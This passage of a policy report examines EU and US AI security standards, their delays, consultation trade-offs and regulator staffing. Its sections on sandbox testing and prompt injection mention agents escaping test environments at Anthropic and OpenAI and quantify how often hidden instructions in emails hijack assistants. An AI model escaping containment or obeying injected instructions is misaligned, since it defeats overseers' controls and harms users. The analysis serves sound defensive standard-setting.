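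Missing standards matter most for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Under the original Article 43 of the EU AI Act, which the 2026 amendment has since revised, providers of these systems could assess their own systems only if they had fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they needed an outside body. Providers in the Act's other listed areas, such as education and employment, generally assess themselves whether or not they have applied such standards, as the German engineering association VDE explains. For them, a missing standard creates more legal uncertainty but does not lead to an outside inspection.

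*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. No harmonised standard exists for this duty, and providers may rely on the code of practice until one does. The current standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so prEN 18282 will not provide that standard.

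The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed official text on the subject, but following it gives developers no presumption of conformity and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the aim as preventing unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's life, including by insiders.

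Some of the code's measures come close to having all four parts. Under the code, developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security where appropriate. An inspector can check both. But the code lets a developer replace listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

The overall standard is much looser, because each signatory sets its own "security goal", a statement of which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal has to cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects. Whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service therefore depends largely on the signatory's own view of who might attack. An inspector can compare the signatory's defences with its goal, but will find it harder to show that the goal was too modest.

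### ETSI's standard and NIST's guidance

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has published a broader AI security standard, EN 304 223, with 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life. For example, developers must security-test a model or system before releasing it. A developer that did no testing would clearly fail this requirement, but the standard doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed.

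Scott Cadzow, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, called the standard "a common, rigorous foundation" in Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. ETSI also planned a companion document on generative AI with more prescriptive specifications, which suggests it saw the limits of general principles. The standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, and told them only to take ETSI's work into account.

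NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, writes voluntary guidance for companies. Its preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) adapts a general framework that many organisations already use. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A profile describes outcomes, such as knowing which AI systems an organisation runs, and lets the organisation decide how to reach them.

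NIST's control overlays are more concrete. An overlay is a set of controls chosen from the agency's catalogue of security controls and adapted for a particular use. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five situations: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The catalogue includes assessment procedures, so each control in an overlay already has a test method. Many controls also contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review access rights. An overlay can fill in some of these, but it is much easier to specify a review every six months than a tolerable rate of successful prompt injections.

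| Document | Status | Object | Requirement | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems | "Appropriate" resistance to named attacks | None | None |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, submitted for comment in May 2026 | AI-specific assets of high-risk systems | Measures against five kinds of attack | Types of test and assumptions about attackers | Short general clause |
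| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | The most powerful general-purpose models and their infrastructure | Developer's own security goal and listed measures | Security reviews and red-teaming | Some technical values, none for overall security |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | AI models and systems | 13 principles | Testing compulsory, method open | None |
| NIST profile and overlays | Voluntary; profile drafted December 2025, overlays proposed August 2025 | AI systems, by type of use | Outcomes and selected controls | Existing procedures for each control | Largely for the organisation to set |

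The pattern in the last column reflects the lack of an agreed way to measure success against some of the most serious threats. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed the international ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI as still under development.

### Testing whether an agent can get out

None of these documents contains a standard test of whether an agent under evaluation can reach systems outside its sandbox. The European draft defines cybersecurity as resistance to malicious third parties, so an agent that escapes on its own is outside the draft's main focus.

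A basic isolation test would be easy to write. Before each run, the developer would try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and the run could not start if the connection succeeded. This check would take seconds and would probably have caught the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents.

It would have helped OpenAI less, because the company's agents escaped indirectly through an internal software service. To find such routes in advance, testers would have to attack the enclosure at least as skillfully as the model they plan to put inside it. That may be impossible for a new model, because the developer is still trying to find out how skilled it is. Tests in which a weaker model fails to escape provide little evidence that a stronger one would fail too.

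A standard could still require defences that don't depend on predicting an agent's escape route. It might require separate accounts with no access to production systems, an independent monitor on all outgoing traffic, and an automatic stop when an agent gains administrator rights. An inspector could test the stop by deliberately triggering the alert and timing the response. The test would show whether staff can halt a run after an agent starts to get out, but it would not prove that the enclosure is secure.

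### Protecting weights against a state

The usual benchmark for protecting model weights comes from a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
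| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

The report recommends measures for each level, so it specifies both what the requirements are and what they apply to. RAND judged that level 5 was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

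Others adopted RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used them to recommend how tightly to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. A March 2025 draft of the EU code set level 3 as a minimum. The final version replaced this with a security goal that each developer defines for itself. Developers still define security by the attackers they aim to stop, but regulators lose a fixed level they could use to compare companies.

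RAND's levels don't solve the testing problem. An inspector can check whether a company has adopted the measures for level 4, but it is harder to check whether those measures would stop a state, since no commercial test team has a state's money, time, stolen software flaws or ability to recruit an employee. If the testers get in, the company has failed, but if they don't, it has shown only that it can stop a team with their resources. A long period without a known theft is also little evidence of security, because a competent spy service would try to leave no trace.

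Regulators may have to accept the measures in place of the result. People who know how states attack would then need to revise the list of measures regularly, and much of that knowledge is secret. An agency with access to classified information could review the list without publishing its reasons, though developers would have to take some of its judgements on trust.

### Why a pass mark for prompt injection is hard to set

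Prompt injection looks easier to measure, because testers can run thousands of attacks and count the successes, but it is hard to decide how many successes are acceptable.

Suppose an email assistant obeys a hidden instruction in 1% of attempts, so it withstands each attempt with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, it withstands all of 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. In general, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

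| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A pass mark that lets 1% of attacks succeed is too lenient when an attacker can email every employee of a large company in an afternoon for almost nothing. To keep the chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds to 1%, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A standard therefore has to state how many attempts it assumes, and the right number is much higher for a public customer-service assistant than for a tool that reads only a company's own files.

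Showing that an attack rarely succeeds also takes a lot of testing. If all of n independent test attacks fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. It takes about 300 attacks, all failing, to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.01%. The provider may have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or connects the assistant to a new tool.

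Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack tested. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) that the strongest existing attack on a test agent succeeded 11% of the time. Its staff and British colleagues then wrote new attacks for the same agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. A provider tested with the old attacks would have looked far safer than it was.

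The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. Suppose that one attack in a set of 100 always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who sends all 100 is certain to succeed. When the US institute repeated its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have come very close to 100% if the attempts had been independent, so some attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers tried them. Real attackers can also learn from each failure, which raises the risk.

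The harm from a successful attack also depends on what the assistant does, so one that drafts replies for a person to check can be allowed a higher attack success rate than one that pays invoices. A provider could reach a rate of zero by making its assistant ignore every email, so any pass mark also needs a test of whether the assistant still does its job.

A standard could instead limit what the assistant can do. For example, it could forbid an assistant that reads outside email from sending files to new addresses without a person's approval. An inspector can test that rule directly, and the result does not depend on the attacker's wording. The European draft allows for such measures among its controls on the consequences of an attack. The restriction makes the assistant less useful, though, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

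### Whether to write standards now

Critics of early standards can cite the standards bodies themselves. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), the joint committee's presentation to EU governments, describes the committee's standards as "highly technically complex" and "the first of their kind". prEN 18282 states that techniques for securing AI are still evolving and are not equally mature for all systems. The Commission defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research, and many defences against prompt injection are still experimental.

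A premature standard could do damage because of the presumption of conformity. If the Commission cites a weak test, a provider that passes it is presumed to comply, and the regulator has to prove that the system is insecure. Developers may also tune their products to the listed attacks. An outdated text can stay in use for a long time, as in the US chemical-plant regime, whose cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without review.

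The legal duties will apply whether or not a standard exists. If standard writers wait for settled science, each provider will have to guess what "appropriate" means, and small firms with no security researchers will guess worst. Provisional standards can be revised. CEN and CENELEC have already accepted this principle in a temporary fast track that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in consultation. Comments from the consultation go into the next version. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will start preparing that version immediately after publication.

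The case for provisional standards is stronger, provided their legal benefit grows with the evidence. Article 40 allows a presumption of conformity based on parts of a standard, so the Commission could cite the mature clauses, such as those on encryption and access control, and leave a first attempt at a prompt-injection threshold as guidance. An expiry date would force the committee to review each provisional clause.

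Regulators could also introduce a common test before they set its pass mark. The Act already requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and cybersecurity they tested for, but it sets no numerical minimum and no common test. If providers of email assistants all reported their results on the same set of attacks, a regulator would know after a year or two what good systems can achieve. Published failure rates might help attackers choose their targets, so the detailed results could go to the regulator alone. Testers would need to update the attacks regularly and keep some of them secret, or the scores would soon measure little more than familiarity with the test.

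## Consulting on rules and standards, and the time it takes

Companies get the legal benefit of a harmonised standard only at the end of a seven-stage procedure. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, and a committee of experts writes a draft. National standards institutes open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone in a participating country can comment. The committee then revises the text, and the national institutes hold a formal vote. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission must then assess the standard before it can cite it in the Official Journal.

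In May 2023, when the AI Act was still a bill, the Commission requested the AI standards by April 2025. An updated request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### Two standards, stage by stage

Of the AI Act standards, prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, matters most for AI security, but only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed the whole procedure.

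| Stage | Cybersecurity: plan | Cybersecurity: outcome | Quality management: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission request | Finished standard due April 2025, later August 2025 | Both deadlines missed | Both deadlines missed |
| Committee drafting | October 2024 to August 2025 | October 2024 to May 2026 | Working group agreed the draft on 14 October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Opening on 27 August 2025 | Opened on 7 May 2026 | Closed on 22 January 2026 |
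| Formal vote | Compulsory until October 2025 | Optional if the enquiry result is positive | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | End of 2026, under a plan of October 2025 | Now planned for 12 January 2027 | July 2026 |
| Commission assessment | After publication, with an added check before the enquiry | Early check in late 2025 led to a redraft | July to October 2026 |
| Citation | No date set | Still to come | 14 October 2026 |

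The cybersecurity enquiry opened 253 days after the due date in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue. Even if it had opened on time, the committee could not have met the Commission's deadline, because the enquiry was scheduled to open in the last week of the month in which the finished standard was due.

Consultation on the CEN-CENELEC draft has since ended in at least two countries. It closed in Serbia on 6 July 2026, according to the Serbian catalogue entry, and in Germany on 15 July. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, so commenters in either country could not draw on this instructive AI security incident.

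The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long citation will take. It was cited 94 days after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's dates. If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January and the Commission works at the same speed, the citation will come in mid-April 2027. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a cybersecurity standard is harder to assess than one about record-keeping and internal procedures.

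### Where the time went

Drafting took the longest. According to the German standards institute, CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity project began on 2 October 2024, about 16 months after the Commission's first request. The committee had planned to spend 11 months on the draft but took 19.

Part of the overrun came from a check meant to prevent a worse delay later. In November, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the working group had sent its draft to the Commission for a preview. By December the Commission had listed changes the draft needed before it could confer a presumption of conformity, and the drafters had started what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". They hoped to resolve comments by the end of January, but the enquiry opened more than three months after that. If the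 Commission had raised its objections only after publication, the committee might have had to repeat the enquiry as well.

The European Commission could have caught some of these problems sooner. It told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The cybersecurity draft still needed major changes ten months later.

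Commission officials blame the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December issue of ETUC's newsletter. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes a committee with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. The shortage is evidently of a particular skill, since few of them can turn a contested research question into a testable requirement, and several working groups may need the same people at the same time. In March 2025 the committee issued a paper on managing stress caused by heavy workloads, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

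A large committee also produces a lot of disagreement. The group working on risk management had to address more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached public enquiry in the same month as the cybersecurity draft. Smith adds that the Commission requested standards in areas with no established state of the art.

European standards usually take even longer, six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027, it will have taken about two years and three months from the start of the project, or three years and eight months from the first request. That is very late by the Commission's timetable but quick for a European standard, which suggests that the timetable was unrealistic.

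Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components, have also been delayed. In July 2026 the Commission proposed extending two drafting deadlines by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The first of those standards came out on 18 November, as the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced.

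### The fast track

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work stopped the AI committee from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they asked it to form small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry result was positive.

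National institutes also vote during the enquiry, so they would still have approved the standard once, but before anyone had corrected the text. If a commenter showed that a security test missed an obvious attack, companies could be using the faulty test until the next version of the standard appeared.

Several committee members objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports warnings that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus" and could have serious unintended consequences. Supporters replied that the changes balanced urgency with transparency.

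CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said the working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. The committee's chair also wrote an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns, according to ETUC's November issue.

Skipping the formal vote would save little time, as the quality management standard shows. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC standard records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June, which suggests that the standards bodies did not skip the vote. Handling the comments, revising the text and voting took 140 days altogether. Skipping all three steps would have saved less than five months, while the cybersecurity draft was delayed by more than eight months before its enquiry opened.

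Stopping new projects and using small drafting groups directly address the shortage of expert time. Skipping the vote saves less time and gives up the corrections that make an enquiry worth holding. The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard, which gives the public some protection, but a refusal would use up the time saved.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards have legal effects, so the public should know who writes them. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working papers, and secure a better balance of interests.

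The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each person. A survey by the committee had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of its members. The Commission also rejected applying its advisory groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because those rules would exclude companies that build AI systems, whose knowledge the committee needs.

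The survey doesn't settle the matter. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with paying clients, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties. A headcount is also weak evidence of who writes the text. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and prepare detailed amendments, while a consumer group may have one specialist for several working groups. This matters for security because a company that helps write a test has an interest in choosing one that its product already passes.

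Smaller organisations told the Commission that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among their main difficulties. Extending a consultation can therefore make it less inclusive. Public money helps a little. ETUC, for example, receives €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work.

On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested how. The inquiry ended six weeks after the Commission cited the first AI standard, so any change will mostly affect later standards.

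### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. By autumn 2025 the Commission could see that the standards would not be ready in time, so on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would make the start of the duties depend on the availability of standards and other support.

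Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June 2026 and governments approved it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Union published it on 24 July, nine days before the first duties would have applied. The law sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

Without the delay, thousands of providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" cybersecurity meant. But during it, the AI Act does not require the provider of a credit-scoring system to protect it against poisoned training data, though data protection law and banking rules may require some of that protection. The Omnibus did not postpone the separate duties of companies that train general-purpose models.

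Fixed dates are better than a start date that depends on when the standards are finished. Many companies on the committee will have to comply with the Act, and if their duties began only once a standard was finished, they would have a reason to delay it by raising more objections. Some of that incentive remains, because the Omnibus has shown that lawmakers will move a deadline when standards are late.

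The new dates also leave little time. If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard in mid-April 2027, providers of listed systems will have seven and a half months to apply it before their duties begin. Another 253-day delay would push the citation to late December 2027, after those duties begin.

### Delays in the United States and Britain

In March 2022 the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires organisations such as power and water companies to report serious attacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA had two years to propose detailed rules and published its proposal in April 2024. It estimated that the rules would cover more than 316,000 organisations, and many industry groups argued during the consultation that this was far too broad. The law required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that date and set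 a new target of May 2026, 50 months after Congress passed the law.

In the United States, companies have no duty to report under the Act until the final rule takes effect, so any delay to the rule also delays reporting. The EU originally set a date for the duty itself, so a late standard would have left companies with an obligation but no instructions. The European approach is harder on companies but puts more pressure on the rule-writers, at least until lawmakers postpone the duty.

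Britain's delay started earlier in the process. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had put it off in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By early December 2026 they had introduced neither. Ministers had not settled on a text to consult on, so a quicker consultation procedure would not have helped.

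### New models during the wait

Nobody keeps an official list of major model releases, so any count depends on what qualifies. Leaving out small and intermediate versions, OpenAI alone released at least seven models between the Commission's request in May 2023 and July 2026: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one every five or six months, while the cybersecurity standard is due to be published 44 months after it was requested. At that rate of release, OpenAI could be expected to release at least one more model during the 253 days by which the enquiry was late.

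The number of releases matters less than whether they change what a standard has to cover. A requirement to encrypt stored weights applies equally to GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But agents raise questions that hardly came up with chatbots, such as which tools a system may use without approval. In October 2025 the international standards committee on AI was still planning to add terms for agents to its basic vocabulary, according to ETUC's November issue. A standard written around one generation of products can be out of date before companies have to follow it.

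### When delay costs more than error

Consultation finds mistakes that drafters miss. For example, a hospital engineer may point out that a required security scan would shut down a machine in use. Consultation also gives a rule legitimacy, and RAND's study of older security regimes found that companies more readily obey rules they helped to shape. It can also protect against capture, where the regulated industry writes rules for its own benefit, by letting outsiders see the draft and object. That protection is weak if only large companies have the staff to read 50 pages of technical clauses and propose better ones.

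Whether these benefits justify waiting depends partly on how fast a mistake can be fixed. Suppose that issuing a rough rule now would bring it into use *m* months earlier and prevent harm worth *b* a month. There is a probability *p* that consultation would have caught a serious error. The error does damage worth *c* a month and takes *r* months to correct. Issuing the rule now is better if

*m* × *b* > *p* × *c* × *r*

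If a consultation takes eight months and the rule would prevent one unit of harm a month, acting now prevents eight units. But acting now also carries a one-in-four chance of an error that causes four units of harm a month. If the regulator can fix the error in six months, the expected loss is six units, so acting now is better. If the fix takes two years, the expected loss is 24 units, and the regulator should consult first. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows that a rule's legal form can matter as much as its content, because it affects how quickly errors can be fixed.

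A requirement to check that a test environment has no internet connection is easy to meet, and a regulator could amend it within weeks if it caused trouble. A long consultation on it would do more harm than most plausible errors in it. A pass mark for prompt injection that carries a presumption of conformity would take much longer to correct. Governments or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited, but the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. In the meantime, an insecure product could stay on sale and be presumed to comply with the law.

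### Faster instruments

Work on the code of practice for general-purpose models began in the same autumn as work on the cybersecurity standard. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office held the first plenary on 30 September 2024, took comments from close to a thousand participants over several drafts, and finished on 10 July 2025. The code took a little over nine months and was 69 days late by the AI Act's deadline, while the standard's drafters needed more than twice as long just to reach public enquiry.

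The code took less time partly because it covers few companies, needed no approval by national standards institutes, and lets each developer set its own security goal.

Some of the work left out in 2025 was done later. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist for the measure the Commission considered most in need of clarification. By then developers had had the code for 15 months. That was still better than having no text, and they could correct their procedures once the checklist appeared.

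The code may have to serve for a long time. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. If it requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for the cybersecurity standard, the new standard would arrive in September 2030.

Guidance can be even faster, since the Commission can publish and amend it without a vote. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might use guidance to fill gaps left by late standards, and that it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications. Following guidance creates no presumption of conformity, and courts don't have to follow it, but a small company can learn from it what the regulator will probably ask for.

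The standards committee tried something similar with a technical report to help companies prepare by explaining what the coming standards would contain. It expected to open the enquiry on that report in early 2026, but in July Portail Qualité still listed the report as under development, along with most of the standards it was meant to explain. An interim document can be delayed just as the standards are when the same overworked experts write both.

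In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the general rules on standard-setting. It wants to set clearer deadlines, make broader use of outside specifications, and let companies use interim results to help show compliance. It expects these changes to cut the average time from six years to four. The AI cybersecurity standard is already on course to take less than four years, so the change on interim results is more useful for AI. It could let companies use the parts that are ready while the committee finishes the rest.

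## Staffing the regulators

The standards now in draft leave a lot to the regulator's judgement, such as whether a developer's security goal is ambitious enough. A regulator of AI security needs people with five kinds of skill to make those judgements:

- Model evaluation, to test what a model can do and judge whether the developer's own tests were hard enough to reveal it.
- Offensive security, to look for the routes that a thief would take to the weights or an agent would take out of a test environment.
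- Defensive security, to judge whether access controls and monitoring would stop an intrusion or at least reveal it.
- Audit, to trace a company's written claims back to logs and records.
- Law, to work out which duty applies, ask for the right documents and build a case that survives in court.

Few people have more than one or two of these skills. An auditor could establish from OpenAI's records that on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert, but judging whether that was reasonable takes someone who has handled intrusions.

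### The AI Office's numbers

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 71 to more than 140, mainly because they count different things. The larger figure covers the whole office. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but it opened with far fewer. That December, *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, put the total at about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The total had passed 100 by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and 125 by that autumn, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

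In 2026, before the enforcement powers began, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office therefore reached its promised opening size more than a year late.

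Many of those 140 people do not work on supervision. The office also promotes European AI and has units for robotics and health, and the European Commission includes economists and administrative assistants in the headcount. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit do most of the enforcement work. Together they had 71 people at the end of July 2026, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. If just over 40 of them were in the safety unit, about 30 worked on regulation and compliance.

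The Commission expects about 40 more posts in these two units during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a separate plan for 53 extra staff, covering centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The two plans may overlap, so adding them could count some posts twice.

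Even 111 staff would be well short of what outsiders recommend. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Voss wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

### Staff per developer

The number of developers these people supervise is harder to determine. Transformer counted 27 companies that had signed the code of practice by mid-September 2025, but this is a journalist's count, not an official register. Meta, a major developer, had not signed, and some signatories are probably too small for the security duties to apply to them. The last column of the table therefore uses an illustrative figure of 10 companies training models powerful enough to fall under those duties.

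| Staff counted | Number | Per developer, if 27 | Per developer, if 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit, 2026 | 40 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Both enforcement units, July 2026 | 71 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Both units with the posts expected in 2027 | 111 | 4.1 | 11.1 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for 2030 | 160 | 5.9 | 16 |

Whether four specialists per developer is enough depends on how long an examination takes. Suppose a team of eight needs three months, or two person-years, to examine one model thoroughly. If 10 developers each release two major models a year, examining all of them takes 40 person-years. That would occupy the entire safety unit and leave nobody to investigate a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

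The ratios also make the office look better staffed than it is, because the two units have other work. Since August 2026 they have also had to deal with banned practices and transparency rules. The Omnibus made the office responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the office may inspect these systems remotely or on site. These tasks will require some of the new staff.

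### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found AI Office vacancies with lightly taxed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Transformer's publisher.

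The pool shrinks further because Commission staff must be EU citizens and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has few such specialists, and that many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Senior posts have been hard to fill too. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had taken it by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

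A shortage of talent doesn't fully explain why the AI Office recruited more slowly than Britain's AISI, which hires from much the same market. AISI had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. AISI also benefits from London's large AI industry. The Commission can't copy that advantage, but it could shorten its procedures and ask for exceptions on pay and citizenship.

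The AI Office has still attracted some strong candidates. Its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. A few such people can greatly improve a unit's work, but they can't cover 10 companies at once.

The posts planned for 2027 will come at least five months after enforcement began, and some more than a year after. New staff will then need time to learn the law and the developers' systems. A government that wants a regulator ready by a particular date probably has to start recruiting at least a year earlier.

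### National authorities

EU countries are further behind. Seven months after the deadline for naming their AI authorities, the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27, and it is unclear how many of those have enough staff. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each authority to have permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. It also requires governments to report on their authorities' resources every two years, so the Commission should have staffing information that isn't public.

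In comments that the Council of the EU collected in early 2026, Ireland asked other governments to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline or to pause before the Commission took countries that missed it to court. In August, the European Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on countries naming their authorities and giving them adequate resources.

The staff shortage does not yet limit enforcement for high-risk systems, because the duties covering them have not taken effect and inspectors have no finished cybersecurity standard to apply. But national authorities already share responsibility for enforcing the bans and transparency rules, and a country without a working authority cannot carry out its share of that enforcement.

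Splitting the work among 27 countries also multiplies the demand for scarce specialists. If each authority needed only five AI security specialists, the EU would need 135, nearly twice the combined staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units. Small countries would struggle to keep five specialists busy, let alone pay them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes researchers' concern that decentralisation could lead to uneven enforcement. A provider might then face a thorough inspection in one country but only a paperwork check in another.

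Pooling specialists would help. A few countries could jointly employ a testing team, or a larger authority could examine systems for its neighbours, while each national authority still decided its own cases. The AI Act allows some pooling by letting national authorities call on the EU's panel of scientific experts.

### CAISSI's year

CAISI's workload grew in 2026 while its leadership and reporting lines kept changing. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its $10 million budget comes to $2 million for each of the five companies. If an expert costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 experts and no computing.

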